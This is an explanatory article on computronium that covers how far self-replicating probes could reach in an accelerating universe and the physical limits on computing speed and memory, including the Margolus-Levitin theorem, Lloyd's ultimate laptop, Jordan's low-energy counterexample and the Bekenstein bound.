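# Turning the Reachable Universe into Computers: What Physics Allows, What It Forbids, and Whether the Spread Could Be Stopped

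## What computronium means and what a future light cone contains

Computronium is matter arranged so that it computes as well as physics allows for its mass and energy. The word usually comes up in discussions of the far future. If machines able to copy themselves from local material left one star system and rebuilt the planets, stars and gas they reached as computers, how much computing could all that matter ever do? Could anyone stop the machines once they were on their way?

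The amount of computing possible depends on how many logical steps physics permits per unit of matter and energy, and on how much matter a traveller leaving now can still reach. Some matter is already out of reach because the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

### The word

The word "computronium" comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the physicist Norman Margolus and the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli worked on unusual computers. In 1991 they coined a related phrase, "programmable matter", for one of their machines, the CAM-8, as Sophia Chen recounts in *APS News*. The CAM-8 ran cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold a few bits. Every cell updates repeatedly by the same fixed rule, which depends only on the cell's neighbours. The grid is as regular as a crystal, but the data moving through it can form patterns of any complexity.

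Computronium originally meant a distant descendant of such hardware. In *Crystalline Computation*, Margolus (1998) expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the far future to be large crystals of identical elements. Identical elements are easier to design, build, control and test, and the program can supply any irregularity a particular job needs. With elements the size of molecules, he wrote, a small chunk of "computeronium" (his spelling) would have more memory and processing power than all the world's computers at the time combined. He was not describing a quantum computer, because he thought quantum superpositions were too delicate to maintain at large scale for everyday computing.

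Futurists soon dropped the crystal from the definition. In November 1998 a member of the Extropians mailing list asked Eugene Leitl whether he had invented the word "computronium" for optimized computing matter. Leitl (1998) answered by quoting the passage from Margolus, which became the reference for a looser sense of the word. Pablo, in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Computronium*, now defines it as the arrangement of physical resources that is optimal as a computing substrate. Tegmark (2014), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, credits the term to Margolus and Toffoli but takes it to mean the most general substance that can process information as a computer. A device needs only a few elementary logic operations to qualify, because these make it universal, meaning that it can run any program given enough time and memory. A phone chip is therefore already low-grade computronium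 by Tegmark's definition, but nobody has yet made computronium in the optimized sense.

The optimizing sense is the one that matters for the far future, but Gildert (2011), in *Why “Computronium” is really “Unobtanium”*, objects that no arrangement of matter is best for every task. A graphics processor with a thousand cores can update a thousand independent pixels at once, but the extra cores barely help it find the hundredth term of the sequence zₙ₊₁ = zₙ² + 3zₙ + 1, because each term depends on the one before it. Having matter rearrange itself for each task would take time and effort.

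Gildert is right about architecture, but physicists derive limits on elementary steps, not finished tasks. One example is the number of bits a machine can flip per second, which Tegmark measures in FLIPS. A limit on steps also limits every task, even if no single machine comes near it on all of them. The safest reading of "best possible" is that limit.

### Why anyone asks

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked how long life could go on processing information as the universe ages. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered what is lost if humanity delays settling the universe. He argued that with very advanced technology the accessible universe could sustain an immense number of people living happy lives, so each year of delay would mean that many worthwhile lives are never lived. He still argued that even a strict utilitarian should prioritise safety over speed, because the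 probability that settlement happens at all matters more than its date.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the volume people on Earth could still affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least one part in 5 billion. This argument assumes that a future is worth more if it uses more matter, and a reader may reject that assumption while accepting the physics. Sandberg (1999) points out in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that physical limits constrain any civilization, whatever its motives, culture or technology.

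### Bits, erasure and entropy

A bit is the information held by a physical system that can be in either of two distinguishable states, labeled 0 and 1. An operation is one elementary logical step on one or a few bits.

A NOT gate turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. It is reversible because you can work out its input from its output. A reset sets a bit to 0 whatever it held before. This kind of operation is called an erasure because it loses the earlier value.

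Unlike a NOT gate, a reset must add entropy to the surroundings. Sandberg defines entropy as the logarithm of the number of states a system could be in, given what an observer can see of it at large scale. In physical units, S = k ln W, where W is the number of states and k is Boltzmann's constant. A bit of unknown value has W = 2, so its entropy is k ln 2. A NOT gate leaves W at 2, because the bit could still hold either value. A reset cuts W to 1 and the entropy to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, normally as heat. At temperature T, this heat is at least kT ln 2, the Landauer limit.

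Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have. A memory of a thousand cells that all hold 0 for certain has a thousand bits of negentropy, and the same memory full of random bits has none. A machine can clear an unknown bit by reversibly swapping it with a blank cell, but this leaves one fewer blank cell. Erasure uses up negentropy, whether it comes from blank memory or from hot starlight next to a cold sky.

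Reversible steps need not use up any, and much of computing can be done with them. Copying a record into blank memory is reversible, and so is adding two numbers if the machine keeps one of them. Sandberg cites a proof that any irreversible computation has a reversible version that needs only slightly more time and memory.

Margolus gives an example of a machine that runs without erasing any information. It is a large checkerboard with one bit on each square. The machine holds the white squares fixed and flips a black square exactly when two of its four neighbours hold 1 and two hold 0. Then it holds the black squares fixed and updates the white squares by the same rule. Performing either half-step twice in a row restores the old pattern, because the neighbours that decided each flip have not changed. The machine can therefore run its whole history backwards.

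No large computer could avoid erasure entirely. Correcting an error maps several faulty states onto one correct state, which is irreversible, and so is much of any machine's interaction with a disorderly environment. Still, the gain from reversible steps grows with size. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) considers a sphere of computing matter of radius R. If its operations are irreversible, essentially only the surface can compute, so the rate of computing grows as R². For the best reversible design, the rate grows as R^(5/2). Making the sphere a hundred times wider multiplies the irreversible rate by 10,000 and the reversible rate by 100,000, while the volume grows a millionfold. The advantage does not last at still larger sizes, where the rate grows only in proportion to R for both kinds of machine.

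### How far anything can still travel

Galaxies recede from one another at speeds proportional to the distance between them. This expansion is accelerating, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unidentified component that fills space. Gravity holds planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies together, so these keep their size while the gaps between clusters widen.

Cosmologists divide each distance by the scale factor a(t), the size of the universe at time t relative to its size today, to get the comoving distance. The comoving distance between any two distant galaxies stays nearly constant as the universe expands, and today it equals the ordinary distance. All distances below are comoving.

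The future light cone of an event contains every place and time that something leaving the event at the speed of light or slower could reach. In a universe that did not expand, the cone would widen without limit, and a signal would get to any galaxy in the end. In an accelerating universe each further year of travel carries light across less of the map. Light that leaves now can cover, in all of future time, a comoving distance of

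D = c ∫ dt / a(t), with t running from now to infinity.

If a(t) doubles at regular intervals, this integral is finite. Ord expects lengths to eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already did, D would be 12 / ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. For light that leaves today, D is 16.5 billion light years, because matter is still dense enough to make the universe expand proportionally faster than it eventually will.

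Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon. A signal sent now towards a galaxy beyond it will never arrive. Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, places the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so light from there reaches Earth stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Long-exposure photographs like the Hubble Deep Field show mainly galaxies that now lie beyond this limit, and astronomers see them only by light that left long ago. The observable universe extends 46.4 billion light years in every direction, but a signal sent today could reach less than 5% of its galaxies.

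Some galaxies that recede faster than light are still within reach, though people often assume otherwise. Recession passes the speed of light at about 14.4 billion light years, which is inside the event horizon. If we send a signal to a galaxy a little beyond that distance, the gap between them grows at first, but expanding space also carries the signal away from us, and it eventually arrives.

Machines travel more slowly than signals. Ord shows that a craft travelling at a constant fraction F of the speed of light can reach F times as far as light can, or F × 16.5 billion light years. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, a craft with a top speed of 10% of light speed can reach a thousandth of the matter that light could reach.

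A probe that must report home has a tighter limit. Each light year it advances uses up 1/F of the 16.5 billion light years that light could cover, and its message uses one more to return. The farthest point from which news can return is therefore 16.5 × F / (1 + F) billion light years away. At the speed of light, this is half the horizon distance, the 8.2 billion light years that Ord gives.

| Average speed | Farthest point reached (billion light years) | Share of the volume open to signals | Farthest point that can report home (billion light years) |
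|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 16.5 | 100% | 8.2 |
| 50% of light speed | 8.2 | 12.5% | 5.5 |
| 10% of light speed | 1.7 | 0.1% | 1.5 |

The middle columns overstate how far a real craft could travel. Expansion gradually slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes, so a probe that made one long unpowered flight could lose as much as half its range. To hold its average speed, it would have to keep thrusting, or stop and relaunch many times.

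The distance in the last column affects whether anyone could stop the machines. Once a probe has passed that distance and keeps going, no order sent afterwards from its home star will ever reach it, and nobody at home will learn what it does next.

These distances assume that the density of dark energy stays constant forever. Davis reports hints from the brightness of exploding stars and the spacing of galaxies that it may vary, but new surveys have not yet settled this. Modest variation would leave a finite region much like the one above. If the acceleration stopped permanently, Ord notes, there would be no limit on which galaxies could be reached. If dark energy grew stronger with time, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, stars and even atoms.

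### How far to trust each kind of evidence

A theorem is guaranteed to hold only when its assumptions do. Calculus shows that there is an event horizon if the universe's scale factor eventually grows exponentially, but we need telescope observations to judge whether it will. Rolf Landauer, after whom the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is named, joked that anyone can write a formula on a napkin and pass it off over lunch as a fundamental limit. He added, "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins," a line that Sandberg quotes.

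Erasing a bit in one tiny laboratory device at close to the Landauer limit does not show whether a planet-sized computer could do the same for every bit it holds.

Design studies, such as paper plans for probes or swarms of solar collectors, establish less. A sound one shows that the machine would break no known law of physics, but not that anyone could build it or that it would still work after a million years in space.

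Machines may fall far short of a physical limit even when it is known exactly. Lloyd warns in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that ingenuity may never attain the limits he derives, though he notes that working quantum computers had already attained some of them in a narrow setting.

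## Theorems on speed: does energy limit how fast matter computes?

Planck's constant, h, converts energy into frequency, which suggests that a system with energy E can do something like E/h things per second. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin proved a version of this guess in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. Two years later Lloyd used their theorem to calculate that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, and many estimates of what matter could compute rest on the same reasoning. The theorem is not in dispute, but Lloyd's figure also depends on an assumption about what happens when a computer takes a step. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a computer that does not satisfy that assumption.

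The operations here are reversible, so the machine must hold energy E but does not use it up. Because a reversible device can recover this energy afterwards, *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) derives no minimum energy consumption from the theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

A quantum system can be in a superposition of several states, each with a definite energy. Each of these states can be pictured as a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. The hands never change length, so the system changes only because they turn at different rates, which shifts the angles between them. Two states of the whole system are orthogonal if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty, as it can a stored 0 and a stored 1.

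Let E be the system's average energy above its ground state, the lowest energy it can have, and suppose that the forces on it do not change with time. Then the time t that the system needs to reach an orthogonal state obeys

t ≥ πħ / 2E,

where ħ is h divided by 2π.

The proof takes a few lines. Count energies from the ground state, so that none is negative, and let pₙ be the probability that a measurement finds the energy Eₙ. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

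S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ).

The overlap is zero when the two states are orthogonal. Its real part is the average of cos x, where x = Eₙt/ħ, and its imaginary part is the average of −sin x. For every x ≥ 0,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Averaging both sides over n, and using the fact that the average of Eₙ is E, gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ. Rearranging gives the theorem.

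The two sides of the cosine inequality are equal only at x = 0 and x = π. A system can therefore reach the limit only by mixing two energies, 0 and 2E, in equal parts. After a time πħ/2E, the hand for energy 2E has made half a turn, and the state is orthogonal to the one it started from.

Physicists already had a similar limit that used the spread of the energy, ΔE, in place of the average. But a system with a small average energy can have as large a spread as you like, if it has a tiny chance of a huge energy. The older limit therefore left open whether a system with very little average energy could change arbitrarily fast, and Margolus and Levitin showed that it could not.

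A state that swings between two alternatives changes at most 4E/h times per second. A computer usually has to pass through a long sequence of distinct states. Margolus and Levitin proved that for an exact repeating cycle of many such states, the maximum rate is half as high, 2E/h. They also showed that an ordinary large object could in principle run at this rate. Each extra joule adds at most 3 × 10^33 changes per second.

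The theorem assumes constant forces and, as *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) notes, does not in general hold when they vary. A laboratory quantum computer works by timed pulses from lasers or microwave sources, so its forces vary. To apply the theorem to such a machine, one has to count the pulse sources and their energy as part of it.

### Bremermann's limit

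The best-known earlier limit came from the mathematician Hans Bremermann, who proposed in 1962 that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second. For one kilogram this is about 1.4 × 10^50, close to Lloyd's figure, but Bremermann's derivation was weak.

Bremermann worked from the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Correctly stated, the relation means that a state with energy spread ΔE needs at least πħ/2ΔE to evolve into an orthogonal state. Many physicists took it to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE requires a time of about ħ/ΔE, a reading that Lloyd calls a fallacy and credits Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm with refuting. Critics also objected that Bremermann had ignored degeneracy, in which several distinct states share the same energy. A sender can use such states to put more bits into a message without using more energy. Margolus and Levitin add that limits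 of this kind concern how fast bits can pass from a sender to a receiver, not how fast a system can change.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd began with a NOT gate on a qubit, a quantum bit that can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Applying a field whose two energy states are equal mixtures of 0 and 1 flips the qubit from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, in exactly πħ/2E. Another reversible gate, the Toffoli gate, flips one bit only if two others are both 1. With suitable inputs it can perform AND, NOT and copying, which are enough to build any logical function, and Lloyd argues that it can run just as fast.

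He then added up the limits for all the gates. A gate with energy E₁ performs at most 2E₁/πħ operations per second, so a computer with total energy E performs at most 2E/πħ, however the energy is divided among its gates. Splitting the energy equally among a million gates makes each gate's maximum speed a million times lower but leaves the total unchanged.

One kilogram can hold at most its rest energy, mc², or 9.0 × 10^16 joules. Putting this into the formula gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd called the imaginary machine that reaches this speed the "ultimate laptop". For operations that cycle through many states, his rate is half as high, E/πħ, consistent with Margolus and Levitin's result, which gives 2.7 × 10^50 operations per second.

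Real computers are far slower, partly because nearly all of their energy is in the mass of their particles and isn't used for computing. For the laboratory quantum gates that already run at the limit, E is only the energy of the interaction between the qubit and the field that drives it. An interaction of one electronvolt, roughly the scale of chemical energies, allows about 10^15 flips per second. Reaching 10^50 would require using all of the matter's rest energy to run gates.

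Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli published a refined version of the limit in 2009. Levitin called it "an absolute law of nature" that no choice of hardware, software or algorithm could get around, according to Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009). He expected computers to reach it in 75 to 80 years if Moore's law continued.

### Jordan's counterexample

The theorem limits how often a system can move to an orthogonal state, so it limits the speed of logic gates only if each gate causes such a move. In a conventional computer, every gate that flips a bit does so, and in an ordinary quantum computer, most gates come close. Jordan, a physicist then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, showed how to run the same computation on a machine whose state hardly changes from one gate to the next.

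He started from a design by Richard Feynman that Alexei Kitaev later developed. The design takes any quantum circuit, a sequence of G gates on n qubits, and adds a row of extra qubits to serve as a clock. Exactly one clock qubit holds a 1, and its position shows how many gates the machine has applied. A fixed interaction lets the 1 hop between neighbouring positions. When the 1 hops from position 6 to position 7, the same interaction applies gate 7 to the computing qubits, and when the 1 hops back, it undoes gate 7. No outside controller switches gates on and off, and each interaction involves at most four qubits.

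The position of the 1 obeys the same equation as a free particle on a line, so it can form a wave packet, a superposition of many neighbouring positions that travels in one direction. For each position in the packet, the computing qubits hold the matching stage of the computation.

Jordan made the packet about as wide as the whole circuit, which gives it a long wavelength and therefore very little energy. The width also means the machine's state changes little from one moment to the next. If the packet covers a million positions and moves forward by a hundred, the old and new superpositions are almost identical, so no measurement could reliably tell them apart, even though the packet has moved past a hundred gates.

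A packet this wide causes a problem at each end of the run. At the start, part of it would sit at positions where the machine had already applied some gates, so preparing the packet would require part of the answer in advance. At the end, a measurement might find the clock at a position where the machine had not yet applied every gate. Jordan solved both problems by adding G idle gates, which do nothing, before the working gates and G more after them. The packet can then start entirely within the first idle stretch and finish entirely within the last.

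The packet thus starts over the first idle stretch, crosses the G working gates and ends over the final idle stretch. These three regions do not overlap, so the corresponding states are orthogonal. The run passes through only about three orthogonal states, whether G is a thousand or a trillion.

Spreading out the clock makes the time of any single gate very uncertain, but the gates still act in the right order because these uncertainties are all correlated. The 1 can reach position 7 only through position 6, and the computing qubits always match the clock.

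The packet also widens as it travels, so Jordan added more padding in a worked example. He put 2G idle gates on each side, which makes 5G gates in all, and started with a packet centred on position G. By the time its centre reaches 4G, nearly all of it lies beyond the last working gate at 3G. He calculated that a measurement then has at least an 88% chance of finding the finished result. The true figure is higher, because he took the spread of the final clock readings to be wider than the packet, whereas squaring a bell curve to get probabilities makes it narrower.

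The machine takes a time proportional to G² to run a circuit of G gates, so its gate rate falls as 1/G. Its average energy and energy spread both fall faster, as 1/G², so the ratio of gate rate to energy grows in proportion to G, without limit. For very long circuits the machine is slow, but it performs far more gates per second than Lloyd's formula allows for the energy in its packet.

Jordan's machine is a counterexample to the general claim that energy alone limits the rate of computing. It still obeys the Margolus-Levitin theorem, since it takes longer than the theorem's minimum time to pass through three orthogonal states.

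### The faster version and its hardware

Jordan also designed a clock whose packet keeps its shape as it moves, without widening. He changed the signs and arrangement of the hops so that the packet follows a wave equation instead of the equation for a slow free particle. The run time grows only in proportion to G, so the gate rate stays constant however long the circuit is.

The strength of the individual interactions sets this rate. If each has strength J, the packet advances roughly one gate every ħ/J. The energy spread falls as 1/G while the rate stays the same, so the older limit, which is based on spread, no longer bounds the gate rate. But the packet's average energy above the ground state, which is the Margolus-Levitin quantity, is still large. The slower design is the counterexample for that quantity.

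Strengthening every interaction as G grows could give either machine unlimited speed at a fixed packet energy, but the interaction strengths would also have to grow without limit. Jordan left open whether any design can reach unlimited speed while its energy, energy spread and interaction strengths all stay bounded. If none can, a cap on interaction strength would be enough to restore a speed limit.

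The clock also takes up hardware. In the simplest encoding it needs one qubit per gate, so the machine has about n + G qubits where the original circuit had n. Jordan found that allowing several 1s in the clock row shrinks it, at the price of interactions that join more qubits at once. His formulas give these sizes for a padded circuit of a million gates:

| Clock encoding | Clock qubits needed | Most qubits in one interaction |
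|---|---|---|
| A single 1 in the row | 1,000,001 | 4 |
| Two 1s | 1,415 | 6 |
| Three 1s | 183 | 8 |
| Ordinary binary number | 20 | 22 |

Interactions among 22 qubits at once are not physically realistic in most settings. Jordan also found a flat layout in which only nearby qubits interact. It needs a fresh column of n qubits for each layer of the circuit and a clock line that winds between the columns. He did not find a way to combine this layout with a compressed clock.

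Signals take time to cross a machine, so its size limits how fast it can compute. If ρ is the greatest number of qubits that fit in a unit of volume and v is the greatest signal speed, a gate on two neighbouring qubits takes at least about 1/(ρ^(1/3) v). For qubits 10^-10 metres apart, about the width of an atom, and signals at the speed of light, this is 3 × 10^-19 seconds. Jordan thinks unlimited computing speed is unlikely in our universe, and he expects assumptions like these about density and signal speed to restore a limit.

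### Replies and later work

Margolus, who helped prove the theorem, gave the most direct reply in *Counting distinct states in physical dynamics* (2021). He accepts that a superposition of time-delayed copies of a computation can pass through few orthogonal states, but objects that Jordan's analysis leaves out momentum. A computer that takes its steps quickly, one at a time, must have small parts close together, because signals cannot travel faster than light. The signals must be small too, and confining a signal to a small space takes momentum and therefore energy. Spreading the computation along a signal's path does not make the signal wider across that path, so Margolus concludes that each step still needs a minimum energy.

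This argument is plausible, but it is only two paragraphs long and gives no formula to replace 2E/πħ. It also relies on the size of components and the speed of light, the kind of extra assumptions that Jordan said a speed limit would need. Margolus and Jordan disagree less than it first appears, because Jordan showed that energy cannot set the limit without such assumptions, while Margolus holds that each step does require energy once they are made.

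Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, also criticised Jordan. He regards the clock machine as a simulator of a computation, not a complete algorithm, and doubts that anyone could correct its errors without losing the energy advantage. The first objection seems weak, since Jordan's method accepts any quantum circuit and delivers its output. The second is serious, and Jordan himself listed as an open question whether such a low-energy machine could tolerate noise and imperfect parts.

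Sinitsyn's example uses a single qubit. A long string of 0s and 1s arrives, and the machine must count the 1s, divide the count by 2n and name a number, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder. With 2n = 4 and 1,729 ones, the remainder is 1, so either answer is right. A conventional machine has to flip at least one bit for every 1 that arrives. Sinitsyn's machine rotates the qubit by an angle of π/n for each 1 and measures it only at the end. Remainders 0 and n leave the qubit pointing in opposite directions, which represent orthogonal states, but each step covers only 1/n of the way between them. At the same speed, each step therefore needs n times less coupling energy than a bit flip. He estimated that trapped calcium ions could process about 10,000 characters this way with a 10% chance of error, or about 1% with three ions and a majority vote. The problem is narrow, but the proposal is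 much closer to a laboratory test than Jordan's.

Some black hole researchers had used Lloyd's rate as a limit on how fast a black hole's quantum complexity can grow. This complexity is the number of elementary gates needed to prepare the black hole's state. *Complexity Is Simple!* (Cottrell and Montero, 2017) showed that a model of a large black hole as one long series of gates must use "simple" gates, which barely change the state, so Lloyd's assumptions fail. The review *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021) also reports theoretical models in which complexity grows faster than this limit.

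In another case, from cryptography, an adiabatic quantum search slowly changes the forces on a machine until its state becomes the solution. Because this takes only one move to a nearly orthogonal state, *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) finds that speed limits set no strict minimum energy for such a search.

Even so, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still presents the old formula, 2Et/πħ, as the maximum number of logical operations that a system with energy E can perform in a time t, and derives it from the theorem. The formula remains a sound guide for machines whose gates flip bits into distinguishable states, which include conventional computers.

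Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, asked whether a programmable computer of this kind could reach the limit. The theorem doesn't answer this, because a system that swings between states can satisfy it without computing anything. Woods found that the answer depends on the part of the machine that times the gates. If this part behaves classically, the gate rate grows at most as the square root of the power, so four times the power gives at most twice the speed. With a suitable quantum state in the timing system, four times the power can give nearly four times the speed. Woods proved that universal computers with either kind of scaling can exist in theory, but nobody has built the quantum kind.

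Woods also corrected a common mistake in adding up the energy. The energy that drives one gate can go on to drive the next, so a million gates in sequence do not need a million times the energy of one. But in a machine that runs continuously, the timing system must be reset every cycle, and Woods's design gives off heat in proportion to its power.

In *Efficiency of Feynman's quantum computer*, Costales, Gunning and Dorlas (2023) calculated that the running time of a direct version of Feynman's clock with k gates grows as k^(5/3). They found only a brief window in which to stop the machine and read the answer. Jordan avoids this problem by adding idle gates at the end, which leave the finished result in place for longer.

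### The standing of the 10^50 figure

Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10^50 per second is the maximum rate at which the gates in one kilogram can flip between distinguishable states, if all of the kilogram's rest energy drives them. It is not a proven limit on logical steps, because a machine can take many steps between one distinguishable state and the next. Any estimate that multiplies a mass by this figure to find the most it could compute therefore assumes that each step ends in a state distinguishable from the last.

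In practice, Jordan's machine would fall far short of Lloyd's figure. Jordan makes the wave packet's energy small, but Lloyd's formula counts the rest energy of all the hardware, including the clock qubits. With interactions of one electronvolt, the faster version would apply about 10^15 gates per second across the whole machine, while Lloyd's formula allows 9 × 10^23 operations per second for a single hydrogen atom. Nobody has designed a kilogram of matter that would exceed 10^50 operations per second, but there is no proof from energy alone that this is impossible.

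## Theorems on memory, density and gravity

A lump of matter with a fixed energy and volume has a finite number of distinguishable states, and this number limits its memory. Eight states can hold three bits, and W states can hold log₂ W bits. Entropy counts the same states through S = k ln W, so the most bits a computer can hold is

I = S / (k ln 2),

where S is the highest entropy its matter could have at that energy and volume. The running machine does not have this entropy. It is in one definite state at each moment, and S describes how many other states it could have been in.

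### One kilogram in one litre

Lloyd worked out this limit for his ultimate laptop, confining the kilogram and its 9.0 × 10^16 joules to one litre. An exact answer would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, so he assumed that all the energy had turned into light in thermal equilibrium. Light at temperature T in a volume V has energy and entropy

E = π²V(kT)⁴ / 15ħ³c³ and S = 4E / 3T.

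The first formula gives a temperature of 587 million kelvin. The second then gives an entropy of 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Lloyd compared this memory to "a little piece of the Big Bang", and nobody knows how to contain or control it.

The estimate is slightly low because it leaves out neutrinos, gravitons, electrons and positrons. The error is small because memory grows only as the fourth root of the number of particle types. Memory also grows as the fourth root of volume, so spreading the same energy through 10,000 litres instead of one would give ten times the memory.

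Ordinary solid matter comes closer to the memory limit than to the speed limit. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and existing quantum computers can store one bit in the state of a single nucleus. A kilogram of such bits would hold about a millionth of Lloyd's memory figure. If each bit flipped 10^15 times per second, the machine would perform 10^40 operations per second. Lloyd's speed figure is about 50 billion times higher.

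Compressing solid matter lets it store more bits per cubic centimetre, but not more per kilogram. Sandberg suggests storing data in the ultra-dense carbon of a white dwarf star by choosing between two isotopes at each site. This would give up to 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre, but that is still about one bit per nucleus.

### The Bekenstein bound

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a more general limit in 1981. If a system has energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R, its entropy is at most 2πkRE/ħc, so it can hold at most

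I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits. This comes to 2.58 × 10^43 bits for each kilogram and each metre of radius. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the bound for Lloyd's laptop is 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Hot light reaches less than a ten-billionth of that.

The argument for the bound starts from black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, describes a box of matter lowered slowly on a string towards a black hole of radius r. The box does work on the string as it descends, and so loses energy. If its centre could reach the edge of the hole, the box would have no energy left, and dropping it in would destroy its entropy without enlarging the hole. Total entropy would then fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

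But the box has radius R, so its centre can get no closer than R to the horizon. There it still has energy ER/2r. Each joule that falls in raises the hole's entropy by 4πkr/ħc, so the total gain is 2πkRE/ħc. The second law holds only if the box contained no more entropy than this. The hole's size and the strength of gravity both cancel out, so the limit applies to any box, even one far from a black hole.

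Physicists disputed this argument for decades. William Unruh and Robert Wald held that known quantum effects protect the second law even without the bound, in which case the thought experiment does not prove it. It was also unclear how to define S, E and R. For example, a quantum field between two walls can have negative energy, and the formula would then require its entropy to be negative. Bekenstein replied that E must include the mass of the walls.

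Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, found a provable version of the bound. He measured energy and entropy as differences from empty space in the same region. The bound then follows because relative entropy, a measure of how well an observer can tell two states apart, is never negative. Roberto Longo and Feng Xu later turned this into a rigorous proof, as *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) recounts. This version is less directly connected to memory, because entropy measured this way can be negative, and the energy term reduces to a product of radius and energy only in special cases.

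In *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT*, Longo (2024) proved a related inequality from the basic principles of quantum field theory, but noted that Bekenstein's original formula still had no complete derivation that holds in every model.

Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, asked whether the bound limits messages as well as entropy. They studied a sender with access to all of space and an accelerating receiver who can detect only part of it. Ordinary bits and qubits obeyed the bound, but "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource that lets a receiver check whether a state matches a given one, could exceed it. When the sender was restricted as well as the receiver, zero-bits also obeyed the bound. This last case applies to a computer's memory, because the machine writes and reads its bits within the same region.

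The bound also limits how fast information can leave a system. *Area-Information Trade-Offs in Acceleration Radiation from Atoms Falling into Black Holes* (2026) shows that dividing a sphere's maximum memory by 2R/c, the time light takes to cross it, gives a limit of πE/(ħ ln 2) bits per second. The radius cancels, so the limit is about 4 × 10^34 bits per second per joule, whatever the system's size.

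### A one-kilogram black hole

The smallest sphere that can hold a given mass is a black hole. For one kilogram, its radius is 2Gm/c², or 1.485 × 10^-27 metres, about two trillionths of the radius of a proton. Its entropy is k/4 times its surface area measured in squared Planck lengths, which gives 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 4,800 terabytes. Bekenstein's formula gives the same number for this mass and radius, so a black hole reaches the bound exactly.

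Crushing Lloyd's laptop into a black hole therefore cuts its memory from 10^31 bits to less than 10^17. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) wrongly gives 10^17 bits as the most that any kilogram of matter could store. A black hole holds the most bits for its size, not for its mass. Doubling its radius requires twice the mass and gives four times the memory but eight times the volume, so bits per cubic metre fall as the hole grows.

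The speed limit depends only on energy, so the black hole has the same limit as the laptop, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, subject to Jordan's objection that energy alone does not cap logical steps. Because the black hole has so few bits, each could flip 1.4 × 10^34 times per second. Black holes lose mass as Hawking radiation, and small ones lose it fastest. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for at most 10^32 operations, or roughly 10^15 per bit.

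To use a black hole as a computer, someone would have to encode the program in the matter that forms it and decode the answer from its radiation. This works only if the radiation carries the information out, an assumption Lloyd took from work in string theory and did not prove. He left open whether anyone could prepare such a hole, even in principle.

### Why compact computers are serial

In a serial computation, each step needs the result of the one before, while in a parallel computation many steps can run at the same time. Lloyd judges which kind suits a machine by comparing the time a signal takes to cross the machine with the time a bit takes to flip.

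Light takes 3.3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross the laptop, which is about ten centimetres wide. Each bit can flip every 4 × 10^-20 seconds, so it can flip roughly ten billion times before a signal from the far side arrives, and distant parts of the machine have to work almost independently. In the black hole, a signal can travel around the edge in about a fifth of the time one flip takes, so every bit can affect every other at each step.

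A machine between these extremes gives up memory to gain serial speed. Compressing it at fixed energy raises its temperature, so each bit flips faster. It also shortens the distance signals must travel. A black hole is the limit of this compression, and it suits long computations where each step depends on the one before and relatively few bits are needed.

### Errors must leave through the surface

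The entropy that a computer sheds when it corrects errors has to pass through its surface, which limits how many errors it can afford.

Lloyd's laptop could send out errors as thermal radiation at its own temperature. This would remove about 7 × 10^40 bits per second from a litre cube with a surface of 0.06 square metres. At 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, the laptop can tolerate no more than about one error per 7.5 billion operations. Even then it would emit 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the Sun, and would use up energy equal to its mass in a fifth of a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run below the maximum speed.

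The error rate is limited to about one per ten billion operations for the same reason that the laptop is so parallel. Entropy cannot leave faster than light, so removing all of the laptop's entropy takes at least about as long as light takes to cross it. Each bit flips about ten billion times in that period, and roughly one of those flips can be an error.

Larger machines need lower error rates. If a ball's radius doubles while its density and temperature stay the same, it performs eight times as many operations but has only four times the surface, so the tolerable error rate halves.

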